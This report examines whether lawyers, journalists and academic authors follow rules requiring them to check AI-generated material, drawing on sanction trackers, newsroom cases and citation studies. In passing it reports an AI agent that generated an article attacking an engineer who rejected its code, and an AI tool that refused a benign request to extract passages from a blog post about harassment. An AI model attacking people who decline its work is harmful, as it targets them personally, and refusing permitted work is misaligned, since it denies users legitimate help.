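These figures don't prove that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn did not compare them with small firms' share of all court filings, and larger firms may catch more errors before filing. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and limited support as likely causes. A lawyer who works alone and drafts a brief with AI is also usually the only person who checks it.

Some lawyers have violated a judge's AI order without realising that it applied to them. In *Oneto v. Watson* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge's standing order required lead counsel to certify that they had personally verified any AI-generated content. Edward Quesada, a lawyer in the case, filed a brief with three nonexistent cases and no certificate. He told the court that he hadn't known Google had an AI feature until his son mentioned it, and that he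 might have pasted the cases from one of its AI summaries.

Quesada also said that he normally downloaded and checked the published cases he cited. The invented ones were formatted as unpublished decisions. He said he had not read them and had meant to delete them, but ran out of time. The judge fined him $1,000, ordered him to take a course on AI ethics and sent the order to the state bar. She found that by signing the brief he had falsely certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry. The ordinary signature requirement did not keep the invented cases out of the brief, and an AI certificate might have failed in the same way.

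Documented cases of false AI-specific certificates are harder to find than cases of missing ones, such as *Oneto* and Ontario's *Kapahi*. This may be because certificates work, but a simpler explanation is that most people who file them were already thinking about AI errors. People who don't realise they have used AI, or would rather not say, file nothing. The closest example of a false certificate is LoDuca's sworn declaration in *Mata*, which was not made under an AI rule.

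In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, a Colorado case in *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025), the court required detailed certification of future filings as a sanction for false citations. People sanctioned this way at least understand why they must certify their filings.

### Do heavier sanctions deter?

Many judges have concluded that small fines don't work. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama wrote in *Johnson v. Dunn* that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough, as Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* reports. The judge removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the bar.

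Penalties have since become harsher in some courts. In February 2026 a Manhattan judge imposed case-ending sanctions because a lawyer kept filing false citations, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The largest fines have approached $60,000.

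The number of offenders has kept rising. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker*, which a legal software company compiled from Charlotin's data, counts 14 US decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. This doesn't prove that sanctions fail, since lawyers' use of AI was growing too. Judges also have no way of counting the lawyers who checked their citations because they had read about a sanction.

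Repeat offenders are better evidence because they had been personally warned. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer who used an invented citation, promised it would not happen again, and then did it again. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned him in April 2026. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one case, including one with four in 30 days. Those four cases are weaker evidence because the lawyer may have filed all the papers before the first ruling.

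A sanction can deter only someone who sees the risk, so if Quesada's account is true, a larger fine would probably not have deterred him. For lawyers who knowingly skip the check, the size of the fine may matter less than the chance of getting caught. Vaquill puts the median penalty at $3,000. Suppose a lawyer who skips the check has a 10% chance of filing an invented case, and someone notices half the time. The expected fine is then $150, which is much less than several hours of a lawyer's time are worth. Suspension and bad publicity are much worse for a lawyer, but they also depend on someone noticing.

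Charlotin's data could help separate the effect of sanctions from that of better models. Better models should reduce errors among both lawyers and people representing themselves, but the threat of professional discipline applies only to lawyers. His downloadable file records the date of each decision and who used the AI, so anyone could check whether the 2026 decline is steeper among lawyers. If it is, better legal research tools might still account for part of the difference.

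### England and Wales

Fabricated citations have also spread in England and Wales, where courts rely on lawyers' existing duties instead of an AI certificate. Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks cases across the UK, knew of two or three in February 2025. His count had reached 76 by 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 by 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His list includes suspected and disputed cases, so it isn't directly comparable with Charlotin's.

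Lee provisionally attributes 18% of the entries to lawyers or their firms and 64% to people without lawyers. Lawyers made up about 38% of the incidents in the April tracker. The lower British share may reflect the mix of courts rather than professional discipline, because 45 of Lee's 100 entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people appear without a lawyer. Lee warns that his figures do not show which group makes more errors.

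Professional duty did not stop Ravinder Dhillon, a senior Crown prosecutor, from citing an invented case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 *Guardian* report that two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response during an internet search. Quesada gave much the same explanation in California, where the judge did require a certificate. Both errors would have been found if someone had looked up the case before filing.

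### When the judge cites a fake case

Judges have made the same mistake, and the April tracker attributed 16 incidents to them. Judges usually check what the parties cite, but in June 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order that had apparently relied on one party's fake citations. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes it as apparently the first known ruling of its kind.

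Two federal judges withdrew faulty orders in the summer of 2025 and explained the errors in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' rules. He had given staff those rules only orally and has since put them in writing. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order, and the court released it before the usual review.

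Demir notes that California now requires its courts to adopt AI policies that address hallucinations. Wingate's new procedure, which is more specific, requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently and staff to print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. A missing printout would immediately expose an invented case, but the printing requirement would not reveal that a draft misrepresents a real one.

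## Do newsrooms follow their own rules on editing AI material?

Newsrooms do break their own rules on AI, but nobody knows how often. A news article usually has no reader like the opposing lawyer in a court case, who has a reason to look up the citations in a brief. The outlet that wrote the rule decides whether anyone broke it. Many policies also make violations hard to identify, because they require "human oversight" without specifying what the person should open or compare.

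### What the policies require

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stories other outlets republish, issued its first standards on generative AI in August 2023, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2023). In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett told AP staff to treat anything from an AI tool as "unvetted source material" and not to use ChatGPT to create publishable content. The phrase is useful because journalists already know to find another source for unvetted material. The science magazine Quanta uses the same phrase in its *AI Editorial Policy* and asks contributors to tell their editors about any use of generative AI.

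AP has since loosened its rules. Barrett's *Updates to generative AI standards* allowed experiments such as AI translation into Spanish, provided that an AP journalist edited and vetted the result. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that by July 2026 AP also permitted AI for early research, document summaries, headlines and story summaries. A journalist must review every AI output, and AI may not replace fact-checking or source verification. The second requirement matters more, because a journalist can review a summary without opening the document it summarises.

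The Guardian also loosened its rules. *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (2026) reports that its old policy barred AI text meant for publication except in "exceptional and specific circumstances". In March 2026 it began to allow limited uses, such as transcribing audio and analysing parliamentary documents. Under The Guardian's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026), a senior editor must explicitly approve any significant use of generative AI in a piece of journalism, and the paper must disclose that use to readers.

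The senior editor approves the use of the tool, not necessarily what it produces, and could do so before the AI has written anything. The code covers checking in a separate section on verification, which applies to all reporting and doesn't mention AI. That section makes desk editors as well as reporters responsible for being satisfied with their sources, and encourages subeditors to challenge doubtful information. The Guardian also requires all newsroom staff to take AI training, according to *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*.

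The BBC's editorial guidelines require human oversight and editorial approval for anything that uses AI, according to the Broadcast article *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Bloomberg News's head of standards told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that nothing goes out without human oversight and that each journalist is responsible for every word they publish.

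Outlets differ on when they label AI use. The Guardian does so when the use is significant. According to IBC, a broadcasting trade body, the BBC labels AI where audiences might otherwise feel misled, such as when AI replaces a contributor's face to keep them anonymous. Both rules leave editors to judge when AI use needs a label.

Some policies require less than they seem to. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) commits journalists to "strive to verify" what generative AI creates. It also lets newsrooms publish chatbot answers without reviewing them first, if the chatbot has safeguards and editors monitor it regularly. A newsroom that adopted this wording could publish a false answer without breaking its policy.

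There is almost no proof that newsrooms carry out these checks. Neither AP's 2023 standards nor the Guardian's rules on AI and verification require anyone to record which claims they checked, or against what. A research review by CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, found that newsroom policies generally call for human verification but few describe it in concrete terms. Judge Cronan's form in Manhattan, despite its weaknesses, does have a space for listing the checking steps.

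The British press regulator IPSO takes the view in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that responsibility always rests with the publisher, whatever tools the journalist used. A byline also works a little like a lawyer's signature, and either can appear on text that the named person hasn't checked. In September 2026 the American news site Cleveland.com put reporter Kaitlin Durbin's name on a story that came out during her honeymoon. She said she had not written or reviewed any of it, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette. The site called the byline an error and replaced it with that of a desk that uses AI tools and promises that staff review the results.

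### How four checks failed

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. Shambaugh had rejected code from an AI agent, which then generated an article attacking him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. The story quoted sentences that Shambaugh had never written, including a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that this sentence does not appear in his blog.

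Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, described what happened in a statement that appears in Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* and, at greater length, in Tobitt's list. He was working from bed with a fever and adding material from Shambaugh's latest blog post to an existing draft. He asked an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim passages for his outline. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, mistook it for Shambaugh's own words, and put it in the story without checking it against the post.

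Ars Technica bans AI-generated material unless it is clearly labelled and used for demonstration, according to the site's *Editor's Note* (2026) by its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher. The rule works only if writers know which of their material came from an AI tool, and Edwards said he did not. His co-author had no part in the error. Anyone who searched the blog post for each quotation would have found the problem within minutes, but the rule Fisher cited did not assign anyone to do this. Shambaugh himself pointed out that the quotations were false.

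Ars Technica fired Edwards and rewrote its guidelines. Reporters must now take quotations and paraphrases directly from interviews, transcripts or documents that they have reviewed, and may not use AI tools to "generate, extract, or summarise" them. The new rules are an improvement because they specify which sources a reporter must consult and forbid the step at which Edwards went wrong. It is unclear whether anyone checks that reporters follow them.

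**Mediahuis.** Peter Vandermeersch had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish business of its owner, Mediahuis. He then became the group's fellow in journalism and society and wrote a Substack blog about journalism. Menno van den Bos, writing for NRC, found quotations he could not verify in 15 of the blog's 53 posts.

Vandermeersch had given long reports to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini and written his posts from their summaries, trusting them to be accurate. One post, about a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, quoted eight people who did not appear in that issue. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the eight describes searching in vain for an occasion when they might have made the remark.

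Vandermeersch apologised and said that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The *Did I Really Say That?* article rejects this because there was no statement to paraphrase. The objection seems right. An editor who removed the quotation marks would have made the posts look safer but left the invented opinions in place. Tobitt adds that Vandermeersch had noticed AI-generated quotations in two articles late in 2025 and had not corrected them, so he had some warning that his method was unsafe.

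This was apparently a personal blog with no editor, so his own check would have been the only one. Mediahuis suspended him, but neither Tobitt nor CJR identifies a company review rule that covered the blog. He certainly breached ordinary journalistic standards, but as evidence about review rules, the case mainly shows what can happen when an experienced editor has no second reader.

In March 2026 the Australian news site **Crikey** removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff, after an AI professor complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of the latest one. Tarnawsky denied using ChatGPT to write the article, but said she had used it to proofread, check that the piece made sense, suggest subheadings and, in some cases, find better phrasing.

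Tarnawsky's use of ChatGPT breached Crikey's guidelines, which prohibit AI, but the site had never sent her a link to them. Its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, acknowledged this and said Crikey needed better ways to catch such problems before publication. Crikey apparently had no safeguard for contributors who didn't know about the ban. Tobitt mentions no factual errors in the four articles. *The Saturday Paper*, which also bans AI in its journalism, also found that Tarnawsky had used ChatGPT and left her article online with a note.

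In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list that included books that do not exist. The list came in a supplement from King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content, but the freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, used AI and did not disclose it.

The *Sun-Times* then published the supplement, in its words, "without review from our editorial team". The newspaper relied on the supplier, which relied on its freelancer to obey a ban. Nobody in the chain seems to have looked up the titles, which would have taken a few seconds each in a library catalogue. The *Inquirer* called the list a violation of its internal policies. The *Sun-Times* later changed its policies to require licensed material to meet its editorial standards, which suggests that the old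 ones had not clearly required this.

AI rules are clearly harder to enforce on outside writers, because editors don't see how they produce their copy. In 2026 the *New York Times* dropped a freelance book reviewer after a reader spotted a resemblance between his review and one in the *Guardian*. His AI tool had inserted material from the *Guardian* review into his draft. By May the paper was reminding freelancers of its AI rules, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents*. In August the *Financial Times* added a note to a column by a Harvard professor, who had used AI to condense a longer draft before submitting it. The *FT*'s code prohibits AI in the writing process.

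### A broken rule or no rule

Other cases on Tobitt's list show that a published mistake and a broken rule often don't coincide.

| Outlet | What it published | What its rules required | Was a rule broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politiken, May 2025 | A fact box with errors about an author's books and prizes | Human control and approval of AI fact boxes | Yes |
| Wired, May 2025 | An apparently invented story by a fake freelancer | Fact-checking and a senior edit, generally, for new contributors | Yes, though the rule was not about AI |
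| Berlingske, May 2026 | Invented quotations and experts | No AI for writing articles; a journalist must process AI output | Yes, both |
| Marie Claire Australia, July 2026 | A chatbot's comment on its own rewording, left in an article | AI allowed for refining wording | No, according to the publisher |
| Wall Street Journal, August 2026 | An investor's opinion piece written with AI | No published AI guidelines for contributors | No |

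The clearest breaches of a review rule happened at two Danish newspapers, Politiken and Berlingske. At Politiken, someone used a public AI tool instead of the paper's own, which draws on its archive, and nobody checked the result. At Berlingske, a journalist wanted an AI tool to summarise experts' comments from an earlier article, but the article was missing from the input, so the tool made up the comments. Both editors-in-chief said that staff had not followed the guidelines.

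Marie Claire's article is the opposite case. The reporter was allowed to use AI, and the publisher could truthfully report that its policy was working, but evidently nobody read the final text closely enough to notice a sentence comparing two versions of a phrase.

Editors can also review AI drafts and still miss errors. CNET, a technology news site, published 77 financial explainers drafted with an in-house AI tool in late 2022 and early 2023. Editors wrote the outlines, then added to and edited every draft. After outsiders found errors in one story, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41 (53%). Only a few needed substantial correction, and others had faults such as incomplete company names or transposed digits.

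CNET's audit covered every article the tool had drafted, so its figure, unusually, has a denominator. Most known cases came to light because someone outside the newsroom happened to notice, like the engineer in the Ars Technica case or the professor in the Crikey case. Tobitt's list is therefore a minimum count, like Charlotin's database of court cases. CNET's figure still doesn't show what share of errors the editors caught, since nobody reported how many they had removed before publication. CNET's tool is also far older than anything a newsroom would use now.

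Careful reading may not catch AI-written submissions, either. In April 2026, the opinion editor of the *Mississippi Free Press* saw nothing odd in an AI-written column by a fake author. He became suspicious only when the author sent an invoice under a different name.

### How common AI text is in American newspapers

The best large-scale evidence comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2026), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 9% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers, at papers owned by certain groups, and on topics such as weather and technology.

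Max Spero and Bradley Emi, who co-wrote the paper, founded the company that makes Pangram, so they have a commercial interest in it appearing reliable. But a modest error rate would not change the paper's main figure much. If Pangram caught all AI text and wrongly flagged one in every 100 human articles, about 1,700 of its roughly 16,700 flags would be false, and the true share would be about 8%.

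The researchers then read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. Given the sample size, the true disclosure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The other 95 articles didn't necessarily break a rule, because many newspapers may have had no disclosure policy, or one that applied only to significant uses.

Undisclosed use also doesn't show that nobody edited the text. Pangram's result depends on how a text reads, so an editor could check every fact in an AI draft, find no errors, and publish it unchanged, and Pangram could still flag it. Conversely, Edwards said he had used AI only to gather material for his outline, not to generate his article, so a detector might well have passed the article despite its invented quotations.

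Russell and colleagues came closer to measuring review when they found that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times more likely than human-written news to contain hallucinated claims. These articles had been published, so whatever editing they received had not removed those claims. But the ratio alone does not show how common the claims are, since it would fit rates of 0.1% and 0.8%, or of 5% and 41%. Small papers that rely heavily on AI may also have fewer editors, in which case thin staffing would explain some of the difference.

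The researchers also examined 45,000 opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. These were 6.4 times more likely to contain AI-generated text than news articles from the same papers, and prominent public figures had signed many of the flagged pieces. Many of the individual cases also involve outside contributors. The gap between opinion and news may mean that the papers' own reporters mostly follow the rules on AI writing, or that the rules for outsiders are looser.

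### Tired editors

For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries. Almost every newsroom regarded human oversight as its main safeguard for AI-generated content, but several interviewees said it was under strain.

Sannuta Raghu, who leads AI product work at Scroll, an Indian news site, said that editors now had to go over copy with a "fine-tooth comb" when they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing it, and that this was tiring them out. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI governance at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, said she had to ask middle managers whose days were already full to take on AI governance as well.

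Scroll responded by limiting how much AI-assisted output its staff are expected to review. The article doesn't give the limit, but a hypothetical example shows why one might help. If an editor has four hours for checking and a proper check takes 20 minutes, the editor can check 12 articles. If 24 arrive, the editor can spend ten minutes on each or leave half unchecked. Either way, a newsroom that records only approvals will record 24. With a cap of 12, the newsroom has to publish less or hire someone, rather than let checks become less thorough without anyone deciding that they should.

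The cap also keeps caseloads manageable, which the ICO sets as a condition for meaningful review and most of the newsroom policies do not mention. But it reduces output, so other newsrooms may resist it. The Reuters Institute cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which time saved was the most common measure of success with AI, reported by 42%. Thorough checking uses up some of that time, so a newsroom that judges its AI tools this way has a reason to count it as a loss.

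The interviews are suggestive at best. Sharma spoke mostly to managers and specialists, who described tiredness and workload but did not measure missed errors. She does not report whether Scroll's editors catch more mistakes under the cap. Fatigue is also only one reason people approve work they have not checked.

Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the group that owns Politiken, suggested adding checks across a newsroom's whole output, because some patterns do not show in a single article. The BBC's James Fletcher gave the example of translations that favour male pronouns, a pattern a reviewer could see in 10,000 texts but not in one. Van den Bos's work on the Mediahuis blog showed the same thing on a smaller scale. He found quotations he could not trace in 15 of 53 posts, which pointed to a faulty method, whereas a single one might have been a slip.

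### Europe's exception for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Reuters Institute. It requires organisations that generate text with AI and publish it to inform people about matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

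There is a good case for this exception. Readers learn little they can use from a label on a thoroughly edited article, and they would probably stop noticing labels if every story with some AI text carried one. The exception also gives publishers of fully automated sites a reason to employ an editor.

An established newspaper already holds editorial responsibility for everything it publishes, so in practice the exception depends on whether someone has reviewed the text. The wording that the Reuters Institute quotes does not require the reviewer to compare the text with any source, or to keep a record of having done so. If publishers expect a label to put readers off, the easiest way to avoid it is to have someone click "approve", and the law would exempt them just as it would after a careful review.

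If regulators accept a policy promising human oversight as sufficient evidence, most large publishers could claim the exception today. Publishers would find it harder to pass off a superficial review as a real one if they had to show who reviewed a particular article, when, and which sources the reviewer opened.

The EU has been developing a code of practice for applying the labelling duty. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is in charge of responsible AI at Czech Television, took part in the working groups and is sceptical about how the exception will work in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told Sharma, meaning the links AI tools give as evidence for their answers.

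In June 2025 the broadcaster VRT found that Ventures Media, which publishes the Belgian editions of Elle and Marie Claire, was running articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. After VRT's enquiries, the articles carried a notice that AI had generated them and that the editorial team had reviewed and edited them. However, a company executive told VRT that the articles came entirely from AI and had "not been editorially reviewed", Tobitt reports. Ventures Media called the practice a limited test. Under Article 50(4), a publisher that claimed to have reviewed AI-generated articles on public affairs could omit the disclosure that AI had generated them, as long as nobody challenged the claim.

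## Do authors obey journals' and conferences' AI rules?

Many authors do not obey these rules. Most of those who use AI to help write journal articles appear not to disclose it, and a small but growing share of papers cite studies that do not exist. Failing to disclose AI use breaks a reporting rule, but an invented reference is more serious because it suggests that no author looked up the source.

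### What authors must do

The usual rule dates from early 2023. On 13 February, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023) stated that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Authors must disclose which tool they used and how, and are "fully responsible" for the manuscript, including any parts that AI produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) issued similar guidelines the same year.

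ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, and "carefully review and edit" AI output. Hiding AI use may count as misconduct. Like many newsroom policies, the text does not specify what authors should compare the output with. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language technology, is more precise, telling authors to confirm manually "the existence and relevance of every cited source" before they submit.

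Journals and conferences differ mainly on whether authors must disclose AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

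*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI disclosure policies at 35 of 65 top computer science conferences. Many of the policies borrow their wording from four professional societies, none of which specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

### One disclosure in a thousand papers

He and Bu also estimated how much AI text the journals published, using the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. Their method relies on AI models using some adjectives more often than people do. As an invented example, suppose "intricate" appears in 1% of human-written abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of a large group of abstracts, AI probably wrote about 20% of the group. The real method combines many adjectives. It gives an estimate for a group of papers but cannot identify which ones used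 AI.

The estimated share of AI text rose from 2023 onwards, at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. Three other detection methods showed similar trends.

He and Bu then searched the full text of 164,579 papers for disclosures. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. By then the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies roughly 17%.

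Most of the policies were not meant to limit AI writing, although the study's title says they "fail to curb the surge" in it. Among journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so AI use could have grown just as fast even if every author had obeyed those journals' policies.

The design also can't show that policies have no effect. He and Bu knew which journals had a policy in January 2025 but not when each one adopted it. A journal that introduced its rule in December 2024 counts as having a policy throughout 2023, which would make any real difference between journals with and without policies look smaller. Journals that receive many AI-written papers may also adopt rules sooner, just as judges often issue AI orders after an incident. He and Bu acknowledge the missing dates and say their results do not necessarily mean the policies are ineffective.

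Their disclosure data are more relevant to whether authors obey. Two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with AI policies, and about 70% of all the journals had such a policy. We would expect roughly this result if policies had no effect on disclosure and journals with and without them published similar numbers of papers per journal. But 76 papers are too few to be sure, and the missing dates are a problem here too.

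The 0.1% figure isn't a compliance rate, because it includes papers whose authors never used AI. One disclosure for every 40 papers' worth of AI text is a better but still rough measure. The reported count covers methods and acknowledgements sections, so it may miss statements elsewhere in a paper, and it can't include what authors told editors privately. Two research letters summarised in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) found disclosure rates of 3.3% to 5.7% among manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ medical journals, still well below 17%.

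### Why computer scientists disclose more

Mohapatra and Pruthi found far higher disclosure rates at two AI conferences. Using a language model to extract disclosures, they found them in 64% of all 19,525 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and in 40% of 3,216 papers accepted at the 2025 language-technology conference EMNLP.

Part of the difference from He and Bu's result probably comes from the field and the date. Computer scientists are used to AI tools, and most of He and Bu's papers are older. The conferences also prompted authors more directly. EMNLP included a question about AI in its submission checklist, and ICLR encouraged a separate section in the paper. ICLR also said it would desk reject (reject without a full review) papers that used AI extensively and did not disclose it. These explanations overlap too much for the two studies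 to show how much each contributes.

The 64% isn't a compliance rate either, because nobody knows how many of the other 36% used AI. The disclosures mostly concern minor uses, and 96.5% of those at ICLR mention editing. Only 23% of ICLR disclosures and 2% of EMNLP disclosures said that the authors took responsibility for the result. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer scientists, and 71% expected such a statement.

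One disclosure appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It said that a language model had helped with phrasing and grammar, that the authors took full responsibility, and that they had "ensured" the text met ethical guidelines. Overlapping authorship did not explain the repetition, and the detector Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. Most likely, many authors asked a chatbot to write their disclosure or copied one that somebody else had generated.

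The statement could still be true of some of those papers, but a description of checks that appears word for word in unrelated papers is poor evidence that anyone checked. The 95 papers are under 1% of ICLR's disclosures, so they don't show that most disclosures are formulaic.

For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* makes the disclosure section compulsory and supplies standard wording, so identical statements will no longer suggest carelessness. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template with a space for authors to explain how they reviewed the AI's work, for example by having two people test the code. That space would be more informative than the rest of the form, for the same reason that the blank lines on Judge Cronan's certificate are more informative than the rest of it.

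### References to papers that do not exist

In early 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited him. The reference resembled the title of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a digital identifier that did not lead to the preprint. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that a co-author of the dental paper said the team had used ChatGPT to suggest references, "which were all independently reviewed and verified". He said the faulty one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected it.

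Several teams have counted such references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked references in language-technology papers against databases, then looked up every suspicious one by hand. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) used results from the detection company GPTZero, whose staff had checked each flagged reference in papers from NeurIPS, another large AI conference. According to the study, three to five reviewers had read each paper. Naddaf and Quill screened publications from five large publishers with a commercial tool and checked the 100 most suspicious themselves. The largest biomedical count comes from a letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, which Retraction Watch covered in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

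| Source | Papers examined | Share with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers from three conference series | 0.28% in 2024; 2.59% in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from 2025 | At least 1.6% |
| Topaz and colleagues, in Retraction Watch | Nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers | 0.035% in 2023; 0.22% in 2025; 0.36% in early 2026 |

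These shares aren't directly comparable, because the studies covered different fields and some searched more thoroughly than others. Sakai and colleagues, for instance, looked only at references that mentioned arXiv or their own field's conferences. Topaz's team used an automated system with 91% precision, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, so about one in eleven of its flags may be wrong. That error rate is too small to explain a tenfold rise since 2023.

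In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from four large collections of papers to real publications. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above its level before ChatGPT instead of judging individual references. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued.

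The same study suggests that journals remove few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Naddaf and Quill report that the company behind their screening tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers, which seems to contradict this. Both findings could be right if journals reject the worst manuscripts but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

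An invented reference is strong evidence that nobody verified that citation, because trying to open the cited paper would expose the error wherever it came from. It doesn't prove that the authors checked nothing. Topaz found that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties because authors may also copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

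A bibliography without invented references is weak evidence of care, because real citations can still be inaccurate or biased. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, told Retraction Watch that such citations are a bigger problem than invented ones, and that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

### What happens to the authors

Conferences have punished authors more consistently than journals have. ICLR 2026 ran every submission through software that looked for nonexistent references. The organisers write in ICLR (2026) that at least three people then reviewed each flagged paper, because the software made many mistakes, such as flagging real references whose foreign titles the authors had translated. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain a nonexistent reference and allowed appeals. About 1,000 manuscripts had flagged references, according to Naddaf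 and Quill, but the organisers would not say how many they rejected for this reason. The number can't exceed 779, the total number of desk rejections that year.

ACL's 2026 conference threw out more than 100 accepted papers for containing false references. Reviewers had caught many false references earlier, but they missed the ones in these papers, which weren't found until a final automated check and then confirmed by humans. ACL later decided that the authors must go through the normal resubmission process.

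The preprint site arXiv now suspends authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as an invented reference or a chatbot's comment left in the text (CERN Courier, 2026). Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026).

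Publishers' responses to hallucinated references vary more. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected published papers, although some were only weeks old.

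Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want publishers to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly because this might make other authors check theirs. Topaz prefers a correction when one or two false references are incidental to the findings. His position seems fairer to readers, because retraction could deprive them of a sound study over an incidental reference. But a correction does little harm to authors, so it would deter carelessness only if journals also routinely screened papers before publication.

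### What detectors can and cannot enforce

Disclosure rules are harder to enforce because undisclosed AI use can't be shown as simply as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Software can estimate whether AI wrote a text, but He and Bu warn that it may misjudge formulaic technical prose and the writing of people whose first language isn't English. Different detectors also give different results. He and Bu's main estimates correlated almost perfectly with those of two other word-based methods (0.94 and 0.98), but less closely with those of the online detector ZeroGPT (0.66).

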